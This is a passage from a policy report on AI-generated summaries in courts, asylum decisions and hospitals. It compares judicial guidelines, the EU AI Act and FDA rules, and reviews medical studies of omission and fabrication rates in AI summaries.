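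If AI summaries tend to err in the same direction, the errors will not cancel out over many cases. Nobody seems to have measured this in asylum or court work, but the three models that Du, Lu and Qu tested all tended to turn doubtful medical findings into definite ones. *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, cites growing evidence that language models make writing and analysis more alike. The column is about judges who draft their decisions with AI, so it supports the worry about summaries only indirectly.

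Open Rights Group fears that errors will affect some groups more than others, arguing that a model trained largely on English-language and Western material is more likely to misread people whose first language is not English. This is plausible but unproven for the Home Office tool, and Open Rights Group itself notes that the breakdown of the pilot's faulty summaries by nationality and language is unknown.

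Officials standardise their work too. Those who summarised McQueen's case used the headings of a ministerial direction, although that direction did not bind the minister himself. A poor template can do as much damage as a poor prompt. A software fault may even be easier to fix, since one correction can apply to every later case, whereas 50 caseworkers would each need retraining.

For that to happen, someone has to look for patterns across many files, including those of people who never complained. The agency would also have to reopen old cases, or the correction would come too late for the applicants it had already refused. The tool may also change. Open Rights Group notes that Microsoft, whose Azure platform hosts the model, regularly updates and replaces model versions, so a test of last year's version may be a poor guide to how this year's performs.

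### Losing the skill of reading a record

French also worries that relying too much on technology will gradually erode the skills of people who resolve disputes. Kyrou agrees, and thinks the danger is greatest for young lawyers and newly appointed judges, who may come to depend on AI before their skills have matured.

Both men are talking about the skill of deciding cases, but the argument applies at least as well to reading files. People who have read several hundred interview transcripts know what applicants usually mention, so they may notice when something is missing. They seem unlikely to learn this from summaries. Still, Kyrou offers no measurements, so his claim is best treated as a reasonable prediction.

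Ministers and senior judges have relied on summaries written by junior staff for generations without losing the ability to think. Many of those junior staff learned the work by reading the records they summarised, and juniors would lose that practice if AI wrote the summaries. An employer could make trainees read a share of their files in full before they see any summary, though this would use up some of the time saved.

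De-skilling would also undermine the reply that people can check a machine's selection against the source record, because that check depends on the reader's skill.

### Testimony that no person reads

The remaining argument would apply even to a perfect summary. According to Kyrou, French holds that resolving disputes has "an inescapably human dimension" and should recognise the dignity of the people involved. An asylum seeker who describes torture is giving information and also asking someone with power over her life to listen. In *McQueen*, the High Court of Australia quotes its own statement from an earlier visa case that decision-makers must consider what people tell them and "appreciate who is making" the submissions.

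When a language model writes the summary and the decision-maker reads nothing else, it may be that no human ever reads what the person wrote. This is the biggest difference between software and a clerk. The minister never read McQueen's papers, but an official presumably did in order to summarise them.

To protect witnesses' own words, the Supreme Court of New South Wales bars generative AI from producing the content of affidavits and witness statements. These documents must also state that nobody used it for "altering, embellishing, strengthening or diluting or rephrasing a witness's evidence". The rule applies only to what parties file, but a summary written for a judge also rephrases evidence, and the witness has no chance to approve the new wording.

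An asylum applicant has at least spoken to an interviewer, so the objection is stronger when a different official makes the decision or when the testimony was in writing from the start. Applicants may also have other priorities. Someone who has waited a year for a decision might gladly accept an accurate summary to get one next week, and might care far more about the result than about who read which pages. But the Home Office does not plan to tell people when it uses these tools, so it can hardly claim that they have agreed to this.

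Having a person read the testimony does not always take long. The records that run to millions of pages are ones like a bankrupt company's invoices, which software can sort without harming anyone's dignity. Personal pleas tend to be much shorter. According to the Federal Court of Australia, the trial judge in McQueen's case estimated that someone used to such decisions would need at least an hour to read and consider his submissions. Even two or three hours would not be long to spend deciding whether to remove a man from the country where his children live.

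## The case for allowing some summaries and barring others

Most courts and regulators accept part of each argument. They allow AI summaries for some purposes and restrict or forbid them for others, on the principle that permission should depend on what the AI summarises, who will use the summary, and what happens if it is wrong. A judge can easily check a summary of a published judgment, and if the judge doesn't, the losing side's lawyers have reason to. A gap in the summary of an asylum applicant's interview may go unnoticed until after she has left the country.

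The rules differ mainly in their starting point. Quebec's rules start with the content of the summary, and those in England and Wales start with how the judge uses it. EU law starts with the purpose of the software, and American medical law starts with whether a doctor can check the basis of the software's advice.

Many courts were summarising with AI before they had detailed rules for it. CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice, surveyed its network of member states in October 2025 and received 33 replies. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) reports that 46% of respondents confirmed their courts used generative AI, most often for summarising documents or other editorial help. None reported using it to estimate case outcomes.

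### Where courts draw the line

The English guidance of October 2025 allows judges to use AI to summarise any large body of text, whether submissions, case law or evidence, as long as they check the summary and read the documents behind it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary adds that AI "cannot replace direct judicial engagement with evidence". Judges may use AI to condense a judgment they already have, but the guidance advises against using it to find one they don't know, because they may have no independent way to verify what the tool produces. Judges may not put private or confidential information into a public chatbot, and the same rules bind their clerks, assistants and legal advisers.

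A year later, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* barred AI from deciding outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, discretion or assessment of evidence, and required a steering group to assess each new product or use before it went ahead, as Scottish Legal News reported. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. The statement also requires the responsible judge to have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, according to Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*.

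Verifying a summary is a weaker safeguard than reading the documents, because it does little to reveal omissions. The position statement complements the guidance and does not replace it, so the duty to read still applies. A busy judge who relied on verification alone would lose the main protection against omissions.

Quebec's courts are stricter. Their September 2026 guidelines let a judge use AI for a summary only if the summary is strictly descriptive, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). It may restate who said what and in what order, but the judge alone decides what is relevant, credible or decisive. CFJC Today reports that AI may also help a judge find information within specified sources, but cannot serve as a source of legal authority.

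Other provisions in the guidelines leave little for a Quebec judge to summarise with AI. Judges should not give AI their notes on a current case or anything confidential, and under the guidelines almost all the material behind a decision is confidential. They should also not give it documents from the parties or third parties unless someone has verified the content, because the documents may contain hidden instructions. The guidelines do not explain what this verification involves. Published judgments are probably the easiest material to summarise within these limits, since they are public and do not come from a party.

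Part of the reason for this caution may be temporary. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026) presents the guidelines as recommendations meant particularly for the current situation, in which the courts have no authorised, secure AI tool. An approved tool would ease the confidentiality problem but would not change the rule that judges decide what is relevant.

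The Canadian Judicial Council oversees the country's federally appointed judges. The first edition of its *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) bars judges from delegating decisions to a clerk, an assistant or a computer program. It encourages judges to use other kinds of help, such as putting legal questions to a clerk, but sets no rule for summaries of submissions, case law or evidence. Even so, eleven courts said the council's principles shaped how their judges approach generative AI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada’s courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*.

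The second edition, released by the council on 20 October 2026, goes further in encouraging judges to use AI. An appendix gives examples of appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses (Mach, 2026, *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*). The high-risk category is a sensible addition because it gives judges an option between using AI freely and not using it at all. Quebec's judges have less discretion because their guidelines advise them to abstain when in doubt.

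CEPEJ gives the most detailed account of where summaries are appropriate. It would let AI write structured summaries of judgments, appeals and procedural documents (including the parties' written claims and responses) if a judge verifies that each summary is faithful to the original. The list does not include evidence. CEPEJ accepts that language models can help collect evidence during an investigation, but does not accept that they should replace a judge's assessment of it at trial.

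It also recommends that courts introduce AI in stages:

1. Basic support, such as extracting names, dates and amounts from documents.
2. More advanced help, such as chronological indexes of large files and drafts of routine orders.
3. Summaries, case-law analysis and, eventually, draft decisions in highly standardised cases.

A court should move to the third stage only after good results in the first two, and with a plan for going back. CEPEJ suggests piloting this in small, uncontroversial claims where all the evidence is on paper. Cases involving children, fundamental rights or the loss of liberty need "full human judicial intervention", with generative AI limited to "technical support functions".

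| | Submissions | Case law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary) | Summary allowed; judge must read the originals | Summary allowed; AI not recommended for finding new law | Summary allowed as an aid; judge must read and assess the evidence |
| Canada, 2024 edition (Felsky and Eltis) | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule; judge may not delegate the decision |
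| Quebec (Canadian Lawyer) | Descriptive summary only, once someone has verified the document | Descriptive summary only; AI is not a legal authority | Descriptive summary only; no view on relevance or credibility |
| Council of Europe (CEPEJ) | Summary allowed if a judge verifies it | Summary allowed if a judge verifies it | Not among the listed summaries; AI may not replace the judge's assessment |

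The Supreme Court of Victoria bars generative AI from judicial decision-making but lets court-approved tools produce summaries, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*.

### The EU AI Act

Court guidelines mostly tell judges how to behave. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a law, and it puts duties on the companies that make AI systems as well as on the organisations that use them. It classifies a system mainly by the purpose its maker intends, and an annex lists the purposes that count as high-risk. Three parts of the list matter here:

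- Justice: helping judges to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case.
- Policing: several specific tasks, including evaluating the reliability of evidence and profiling people in criminal investigations.
- Asylum: helping officials to examine applications, including the reliability of the evidence.

High-risk systems are legal, as CEPEJ points out, but they must meet strict requirements. The maker must manage the risks, document how the system works, build in logging, and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it.

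The asylum entry is broad enough to cover a tool that summarises interviews for the officials who decide claims. (The Act does not apply to the Home Office's tool because the UK has left the EU.) The policing entry is narrower. Software that condenses a case file for a prosecutor does not obviously evaluate the reliability of evidence, so it might not count as high-risk. Yet a false detail in a police summary could contribute to a guilty plea, as in Calder and colleagues' hypothetical case.

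Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a system with a purpose listed as high-risk from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also fit one of four descriptions, one of which is that it performs a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The Act's preamble gives the example of file-handling software, with functions such as indexing, searching, text processing and translation. It does not mention summaries, although "text processing" could include them.

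The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate characteristics such as behaviour or reliability.

The maker is the first to judge whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasons. Regulators can disagree later, but the maker has a commercial interest in calling its product preparatory. It also has to classify the product before it knows whether customers will read the source record.

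The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has delayed them to December 2027. Until then, a court that buys a summary tool has to rely on data protection law, its own testing and guidelines such as CEPEJ's.

### When a medical summary becomes a medical device

American law has the same difficulty with patient records. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then require evidence about it before it goes on sale. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act excluded several kinds of software from that definition, and two of the exclusions could apply to summary tools.

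The first covers software that stores, transfers or displays patient records, but not software meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. An AI summary falls somewhere between a program that shows a doctor the whole chart, which is clearly covered, and one that reads the chart and names a disease, which clearly is not. If a tool meant only to shorten the fictional Mrs A's record changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", it gives her doctor a firmer diagnosis than the hospital made.

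The second exclusion covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals to decide what to do. It has four conditions:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as scans or heart traces.
- It displays or analyses medical information, for example about a patient.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
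- The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them.

The FDA relaxed one point in its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Software that gives a single recommendation had usually not qualified for the exclusion. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

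The conditions were written for recommendations and fit summaries awkwardly. A tool that only condenses past notes will probably escape device regulation under one exclusion or the other. If it also suggests a diagnosis or a drug, its maker has to show that the doctor can see the reasons for the suggestion. Linking each statement to its source passage helps, but the links don't show the doctor why something was left out.

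The FDA has also recognised that people are more prone to automation bias when a decision is urgent, because they have less time to check. That is a good reason to be stricter about summaries in an emergency department than in a clinic where the doctor has the chart open. A hospital may buy a summary tool whose accuracy the FDA has never examined, and it then has to test the tool itself or trust the company's testing.

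### One bail file under every rule

The police have charged Mr K, an invented defendant, with robbery. A judge has to decide whether to release him on bail or hold him until trial, and the main dispute is whether he would turn up for it. The file has 300 pages of police reports, witness statements, court records and letters. Page 88 records that he missed a hearing on 14 May 2025. Page 212 is a letter from the hospital that operated on him that day.

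An AI tool reduces the file to two pages, less than 1% of its length. The summary mentions the missed hearing but leaves out the letter. Although every statement in it is true, the omission is a material error because Mr K could spend months in custody as a result.

In England and Wales the judge may use this summary if it comes from an approved tool, but not from a public chatbot, because the file contains private information. The judge must then read the underlying documents, and the guidance makes no exception for short hearings. A judge who only checks the summary will look up page 88, see that Mr K did miss the hearing, and move on without reading page 212.

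In Quebec the judge could hardly produce the summary, because nearly all of the file comes from the parties or third parties and much of it is confidential. An approved tool might solve that problem, but the summary would still have to avoid any judgment about relevance, which is difficult when 298 pages must be cut.

Under the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, the judge could seek help with the file but would have to decide alone. Felsky and Eltis also tell judges to be more cautious where AI's potential impact is greater, and few decisions affect a person more than custody. This advice is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the judge should open the summary.

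Bail is a decision about liberty, and CEPEJ allows AI to provide only technical support for such decisions. It does not list summaries as technical support, and it places them in the last of its three stages, after courts have gained experience with simpler tools in minor civil claims. The most natural reading is that AI could extract the dates from Mr K's file but should not summarise the case for the judge.

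Under the EU AI Act, the tool would be helping a judge to research facts, so it would be high-risk from December 2027 unless it qualified as preparatory. Its maker could argue that it is preparatory because the judge will read the file anyway, but that argument would be weak if the maker had advertised the tool as a way to avoid reading the file. The argument would fail if the tool also rated Mr K's reliability, because that is profiling. The FDA would have no role, because a hospital letter in a court file does not make the court's software a medical device.

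The rules for judges also leave a gap, because a prosecutor could produce the same two pages with AI and hand them to the court. The English guidance holds lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, but they need not use a tool the judiciary has approved. Mr K's lawyer can at least correct a summary the prosecution has filed, if she has found page 212 herself, whereas she may never see one the judge made in private.

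### Can preparation be kept apart from decision?

All these rules depend to some extent on a distinction between preparing a decision and making it. CEPEJ would limit generative AI to "auxiliary or preparatory tasks", the EU exempts preparatory tasks, and the English position statement forbids AI to displace the assessment of evidence. Here is what software might produce about Mr K's missed hearing, starting with the most modest task:

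- Search result: "14 May 2025 appears on pages 88 and 212."
- Chronology: "14 May 2025: missed a hearing (p. 88); had an operation (p. 212)."
- Descriptive summary: "The prosecutor says that Mr K missed a hearing. His lawyer says that he was in hospital."
- Assessment: "Mr K had a good reason for missing the hearing."
- Recommendation: "Mr K is likely to attend his trial."

Most people could easily tell these apart, so the distinction is real. Quebec draws its line between the third and the fourth. That line is harder to apply when the summary has to be short. Suppose the file describes 400 events and a two-page summary has room for 40. The tool can describe those 40 in neutral words, but by leaving out the other 360 it makes 360 decisions about relevance, which Quebec's courts reserve for the judge.

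The problem shrinks if the summary is longer. A 30-page chronology could hold nearly all the events in Mr K's file, leaving the software very little to choose. The problem also shrinks if the judge decides in advance what matters, for example by asking for every hearing Mr K missed and every explanation anyone gave. The tool then only collects these, although it could still miss something. This method fails when the judge doesn't know what to ask for, which may happen often with an unfamiliar file.

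By contrast, Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, argues that Quebec's line is too strict. He accepts that AI should not weigh evidence or decide cases, but he told Canadian Lawyer that confining it to bare description ignores its strength, "which is pointing out inconsistencies". In Mr K's case, the software would help most by putting pages 88 and 212 side by side, which requires judging that the letter is relevant to the missed hearing.

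His objection is reasonable, but pointing out a conflict is safer than resolving it. The judge loses a minute if the software flags two unrelated pages, but may never see the letter if it concludes that Mr K had no excuse. A better rule might let AI add things for the judge to consider, even when this involves some judgment, and be much stricter about letting it leave things out. CEPEJ's stages fit this idea fairly well, since an index that directs the judge to pages in the file comes before a summary that the judge could read instead of the file.

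Administrative tasks can be hard to classify too. The British government is testing AI in the Crown Court for tasks that include identifying cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News. If the software misses a completed report and marks a case as not ready, a defendant in custody may wait longer for trial without a judge having decided on the delay.

Some courts may not need to distinguish between allowed and barred summaries. In a 2023 Canadian immigration case cited by Felsky and Eltis, Justice Brown held that a decision should be judged on whether it is reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used". A different test, he wrote, would "elevate process over substance". This approach avoids arguments about what counts as preparatory, but it applies only after a decision has been made and challenged. Even then, a court may find a bail refusal that mentions a missed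 hearing entirely reasonable if it has not seen a relevant detail that the summary left out.

### The regulators' defence

Regulators do not need a perfectly sharp line. Many useful legal rules, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care, have unclear borders that courts work out case by case. By any definition, preparatory work includes extracting the invoice numbers in a debt claim and excludes recommending that Mr K stay in prison. A rule that settles such cases is already worth having, and regulators can add examples for harder ones, as the Canadian Judicial Council has done.

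The better rules also do not depend on this distinction alone. Under CEPEJ's guidelines, a bail summary is also subject to a restriction on cases about liberty, a requirement that earlier stages have succeeded, and verification by a judge. These safeguards remain even if a court wrongly labels the summary preparatory. CEPEJ also wants judges to be free to depart from AI suggestions without giving reasons, and to refuse them altogether. This protects judges from pressure to agree with the software, since a judge who had to justify every departure would soon find it easier to agree.

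Another advantage is that somebody remains answerable for mistakes. Quebec's guidelines state that "no error can be attributed to the tool used", and every other court body here also leaves responsibility with the judge. Mr K can appeal against a judge's decision, but he could do little about a summary that nobody was responsible for. However, the judge's responsibility helps him only if someone discovers the mistake, and it does not give the judge more time to read.

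If courts banned all AI summaries, some judges would probably use them anyway, on public chatbots and without telling anyone. Approved tools at least let a court protect confidential files, keep logs and look for repeated errors. If courts allowed all AI summaries, they would be applying the same rule to a decision about someone's liberty as to a dispute over an unpaid bill.

These are good arguments for drawing a line, but they all assume that a person can and will check what the software produces. CEPEJ warns of a "bubble effect", in which judges who are impressed by a tool come to trust its summaries and stop consulting the documents. Felsky and Eltis wrote in a 2024 footnote that human verification of AI content "may not be achievable" as models evolve. A summary of a single file can always be checked in principle, because the file is there to read. In Mr K's case, that depends on whether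 the court gives the judge enough time to read 300 pages before the hearing.

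## How accurate AI summaries of medical records are

Researchers have measured the accuracy of AI summaries far more thoroughly in medicine than in law or policing. The medical studies mostly tested summaries of hospital stays, and in most of them doctors rated AI summaries about as highly as summaries written by other doctors. Both kinds contained errors, and the most common fault in the AI summaries was missing information.

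### AI summaries against doctors' summaries

The most careful comparison is *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), from the University of California, San Francisco. It covers 100 randomly selected hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the notes from each stay, and 22 physicians rated its summaries and the original doctors' summaries without knowing which was which. For each stay, two hospital physicians also checked both summaries against the full notes for errors. This allowed the study to count the doctors' mistakes as well as the model's, which is impossible in studies that treat the doctor's summary as the correct answer.

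Reviewers rated the AI and doctors' summaries almost the same for overall quality, at 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5, and had no clear preference. But the AI summaries contained more errors, an average of 2.91 each against 1.82, mostly because they had more omissions (1.75 against 0.86). Fabrications were rare in both, averaging 0.23 per AI summary and 0.31 per doctor's summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the doctors' apparent fabrications may have been true facts that they remembered but nobody had written down.

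The reviewers also rated how much harm each error could do, from 0 to 7. On average, errors in the AI summaries and the doctors' summaries were equally harmful. The AI summaries as a whole scored higher for potential harm, at 0.84 against 0.36, perhaps because they contained more errors. Both scores are below the level for brief distress or inconvenience. Six errors in the AI summaries and five in the doctors' could have caused permanent harm, and ten of those eleven were omissions.

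At NYU Langone in New York, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) measured how much editing a summary needs before it is good enough to use (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*). They used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days from December 2023. Ten junior doctors spent ten minutes with each patient's record and then had three minutes to improve a summary, without knowing whether a doctor or Epic's AI tool had written it. They changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctor-written text. These percentages are the fewest single-character changes that would turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer one.

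Light editing may mean that a summary was good to begin with, or that an editor with three minutes missed its faults. Small and colleagues therefore asked eight senior physicians to compare the edited versions. They found the AI versions more complete but less free of fabrications than the doctors' versions. On fabrications, the doctor's version was better in 26% of comparisons and the AI version in 9.5%, and the physicians saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the physicians attributed many to awkward wording or events in the wrong order.

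The 2023 tool's design explains part of this. Its models could not take in a whole chart, so GPT-3.5 first summarised each note. GPT-4 then merged these into daily summaries, identified the changes between days, and wrote the final text mainly from those changes. Small and colleagues report that summarising summaries often muddled the order of events, and that newer models with longer context windows no longer need this step.

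A later version of the Epic tool, running on GPT-4o, did not use this workaround at a university hospital in Groningen. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of Dutch summaries from 16 departments, again without knowing who wrote them. The AI and physician summaries both had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The AI summaries were more concise, less complete and about as correct.

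But the clinicians were less willing to rely on the AI summaries. Two clinicians read each pair, and both said they would trust the doctor's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%. Both rejected nine of the AI summaries and none of the doctors'. Among the 20 least complete AI summaries, ten lacked the clinical course, which is the main thing such a summary is meant to convey, and nine lacked the plan for managing the patient's condition.

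The clinicians in Groningen reported no fabrications. But they read the summaries without the patients' records, so they could have spotted a fabrication only if it sounded implausible. They would have had no way to tell that the fictional Mrs A's scan had never been booked.

Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, tested the kind of summary that a British family doctor might read before seeing a patient. Seven doctors invented 70 patient records, each with ten consultations, then summarised one another's records in about 100 words each. GPT-4 got the same instructions. Three other doctors from the group rated each summary with the record in front of them. The doctors' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and the AI summaries 7.00.

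The AI summaries were about as accurate as the doctors', with 11 inaccuracies compared with 12. The raters called only one of these errors a hallucination. GPT-4 had written that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the diabetes was getting worse, when the real reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. The AI summaries were less likely to omit important information but contained more padding. The raters guessed correctly about 90% of the time whether a person or a machine had written a summary, so any prejudice for or against AI could have affected the scores.

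Whether AI summaries leave out more than doctors' summaries seems to depend partly on their length. In New York, the AI summaries averaged 282 words before editing and the doctors' 226, and the edited AI versions were more complete. In Groningen, the AI summaries were shorter than the doctors' (124 words against 204) and less complete. The San Francisco reviewers also found the AI summaries more concise and less comprehensive. These hospitals differed in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. If length does matter, a hospital could reduce omissions by asking for longer summaries, but doctors would then have more to read, and Cim and colleagues found that models do not always produce the length requested.

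AI's clearest lead over doctors comes from *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-4.1 on 120 cases at a hospital in Granollers, Spain. Ten family doctors from outside the hospital gave the AI reports 8.14 out of 10 and the physicians' reports 7.30. The raters knew which reports came from AI, and only one of them rated each case, which weakens the result.

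The physicians' reports were better only in the allergies section, where the AI tended to use stock phrases that left it unclear whether anyone had checked for allergies. This may be the worst section to be vague in, because Mrs A's family doctor could manage without a well-organised list of her secondary diagnoses but needs to know how she reacted to penicillin.

### What physicians report when they use the tools

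Outside reviewers can compare a summary with the notes, but a physician who has treated the patient also knows things that aren't in the notes. Two Californian trials, at Stanford and San Diego, relied on error reports from the physicians who used the tools.

The Stanford tool, MedAgentBrief, works through a chart in stages. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe the steps:

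1. A language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note.
2. The model reads the other progress notes in date order. After each one it adds any important information to the draft and tags the new statements with the note they came from.
3. The model checks the draft for claims that the notes do not support.
4. The software turns the tags into links to the source notes.

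The researchers tested the staged method on 30 past patients. Senior physicians picked three facts from each patient's original discharge summary that any good summary should include, such as an appointment the following week to remove a small skin cancer. Ten language models then voted on whether an AI summary included each fact. GPT-4o's summaries included 48% of the facts when it read all the notes at once and 65% when it used the staged method. Some other models did better, but the staged method helped every model the researchers tried.

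The voting models agreed well with a panel of seven physicians, slightly better than a single physician did. Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers are bad at detecting omissions, but the Stanford models had an easier task because physicians had already specified which facts to look for. The models' votes therefore could not reveal the omission of any other fact.

The voters also found contradictions, at rates of 10% to 25% depending on the system. In one case a patient had switched from one blood thinner to another, but the summary described this only as starting the second drug. A doctor who later read the summary would not learn that the patient had taken a different blood thinner before, or wonder why it was stopped.

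Stanford then used the tool on a 24-bed unit from August to October 2025, running it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It wrote a new draft for each patient every night, and the unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email in the morning, to use or ignore. Of 384 discharges, 219 (57%) had a final summary that contained AI text.

The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and fabrications in 2. They thought that, even without editing, 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm, 11 had some potential for mild harm, and one was likely to cause moderate harm. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes that last draft. It correctly stated that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral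 antibiotics as a precaution because of an unrelated condition. A reader could have concluded that the original infection still needed treating. Independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk.

These figures probably overstate the tool's accuracy. The 100 ratings cover 88 of the 219 drafts that physicians used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use, and a bad draft is more likely to go unused. If half of the unused drafts had an omission, about six of the 12 rated ones would have had one, leaving 19 of the 25 drafts with omissions among the 88 that physicians used. The share with an omission across all 384 discharges would then be about 34% instead of 25%. The true figure could still be close to 25%, since a physician may ignore a good draft out of habit or because the summary is already written.

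The San Diego trial of Epic's chart-review tool collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues sorted the comments by theme and found 71 instances of praise, 46 of missing information, 20 of confusing information and 5 of fabricated or otherwise wrong information. These numbers are not error rates, because physicians would not have commented on errors they didn't notice. Physicians could also mark a summary as positive or negative. Some summaries marked as positive still received critical comments, so a hospital that monitored the tool only by counting positive marks would miss those criticisms.

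These results are also dated because the tool used a 2023 model with an 8,192-token limit. GPT-5.1, which Kahl and colleagues give as an example of a newer model, accepts 400,000 tokens. The physicians mentioned the tool's limit or similar technical problems 27 times. A newer model would probably fix omissions that occurred because a note didn't fit within the limit. But the tool also left out facts from notes it had processed. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it summarised.

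### Time saved and burnout

The Stanford physicians believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but the median time recorded in the hospital's computer logs fell only from 10.7 minutes to 7.8. Five of the seven physicians became faster and two became slower, and with so few to compare, even that saving could be due to chance. The researchers think the physicians overestimated the time they saved because checking a draft felt like less effort than writing from scratch.

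The physicians' burnout scores improved from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. A fall of that size is unlikely to be chance, but the unit had no comparison group, so something else may have changed between the two surveys. They also knew that the hospital was testing a tool meant to help them. A separate measure of mental workload hardly changed.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital. It randomly assigned eye doctors to edit AI drafts or write from a template, and 17 of them finished. Those with AI drafts completed discharge summaries about a minute sooner, though that difference could be due to chance, and they took longer over referral letters. The patients were simulated, so the doctors had no memory of them to draw on.

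So far, there is better evidence that AI summaries give doctors relief than that they save time. The relief is worth having, but a hospital that buys a summary tool to see more patients should measure the time saved rather than ask its doctors to estimate it.

Stanford kept MedAgentBrief running for six months after the pilot and switched it off in April 2026, before its records supplier introduced a similar tool. The pilot's results do not apply to the replacement. Stanford University reports that the researchers plan to develop a way to evaluate tools that hospitals buy.

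### Why the error rates differ so much

Published fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. Some of this variation is due to the quality of the tools, but much of it is due to how researchers count fabrications.

The lowest figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers generated 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and methods. Doctors compared the notes with the transcripts sentence by sentence and found fabrications in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. The rate looks much higher when counted per note, at about two such sentences for every five notes.

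The omission rate is even harder to interpret. Asgari and colleagues found that 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%, held relevant information that the note left out. But that total includes the many things people say in a consultation that no one would want in a medical note, which lowers the rate. Each note had nearly four omissions on average.

Other researchers count the notes that contain at least one error. At the University of California, Davis, physicians tried software that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that the physicians found omissions in 18% of 356 drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. This table shows how the unit affects the numbers:

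| | What the researchers counted | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Share of sentences in the note (fabrications) or transcript (omissions) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| The same data, per note | Average number in each note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Share of notes with at least one | 11.5% | 18% |
| Stanford pilot | Share of rated drafts with at least one | 2% | 25% |
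| San Francisco comparison | Average number in each AI summary | 0.23 | 1.75 |

The texts in the table also differ. The software at Davis and the system that Asgari and colleagues tested turned a single conversation into a note, which is a different task from condensing a week of hospital records. Even summaries of records vary widely. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, July 2026) tested summaries that were only one sentence long. A longer summary can contain more facts, but also more mistakes.

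The number of errors found also depends on who looks for them and what information they have. The San Francisco researchers had two reviewers check each summary and combined their lists, which finds more errors than one reviewer would. The Stanford physicians could draw on their memory of the patient, while the clinicians in Groningen had only the summary.

Reviewers can also disagree with each other, or react strongly to one kind of fault. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons gave 150 ratings for correctness, of which 35 were a 1 or 2 out of 5. Of those low ratings, 26 concerned what looked at first like errors in the dates after an operation.

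Perhaps the most important difference is how serious a fault has to be before it counts. The physicians at Davis used a low threshold, reporting an omission whenever a draft lacked something they would have included. They thought only 2% of the drafts had an omission that could do serious harm. In an earlier test of emergency department summaries, Williams and colleagues looked for missing clinically relevant information. Kahl and colleagues cite that test as finding omissions in 47% of summaries.

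Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is close to what "material error" means in this report. They classed 44% of the fabrications as major but only 17% of the omissions. Omissions outnumbered fabrications by nine to one overall, and still outnumbered them by between three and four to one among major errors.

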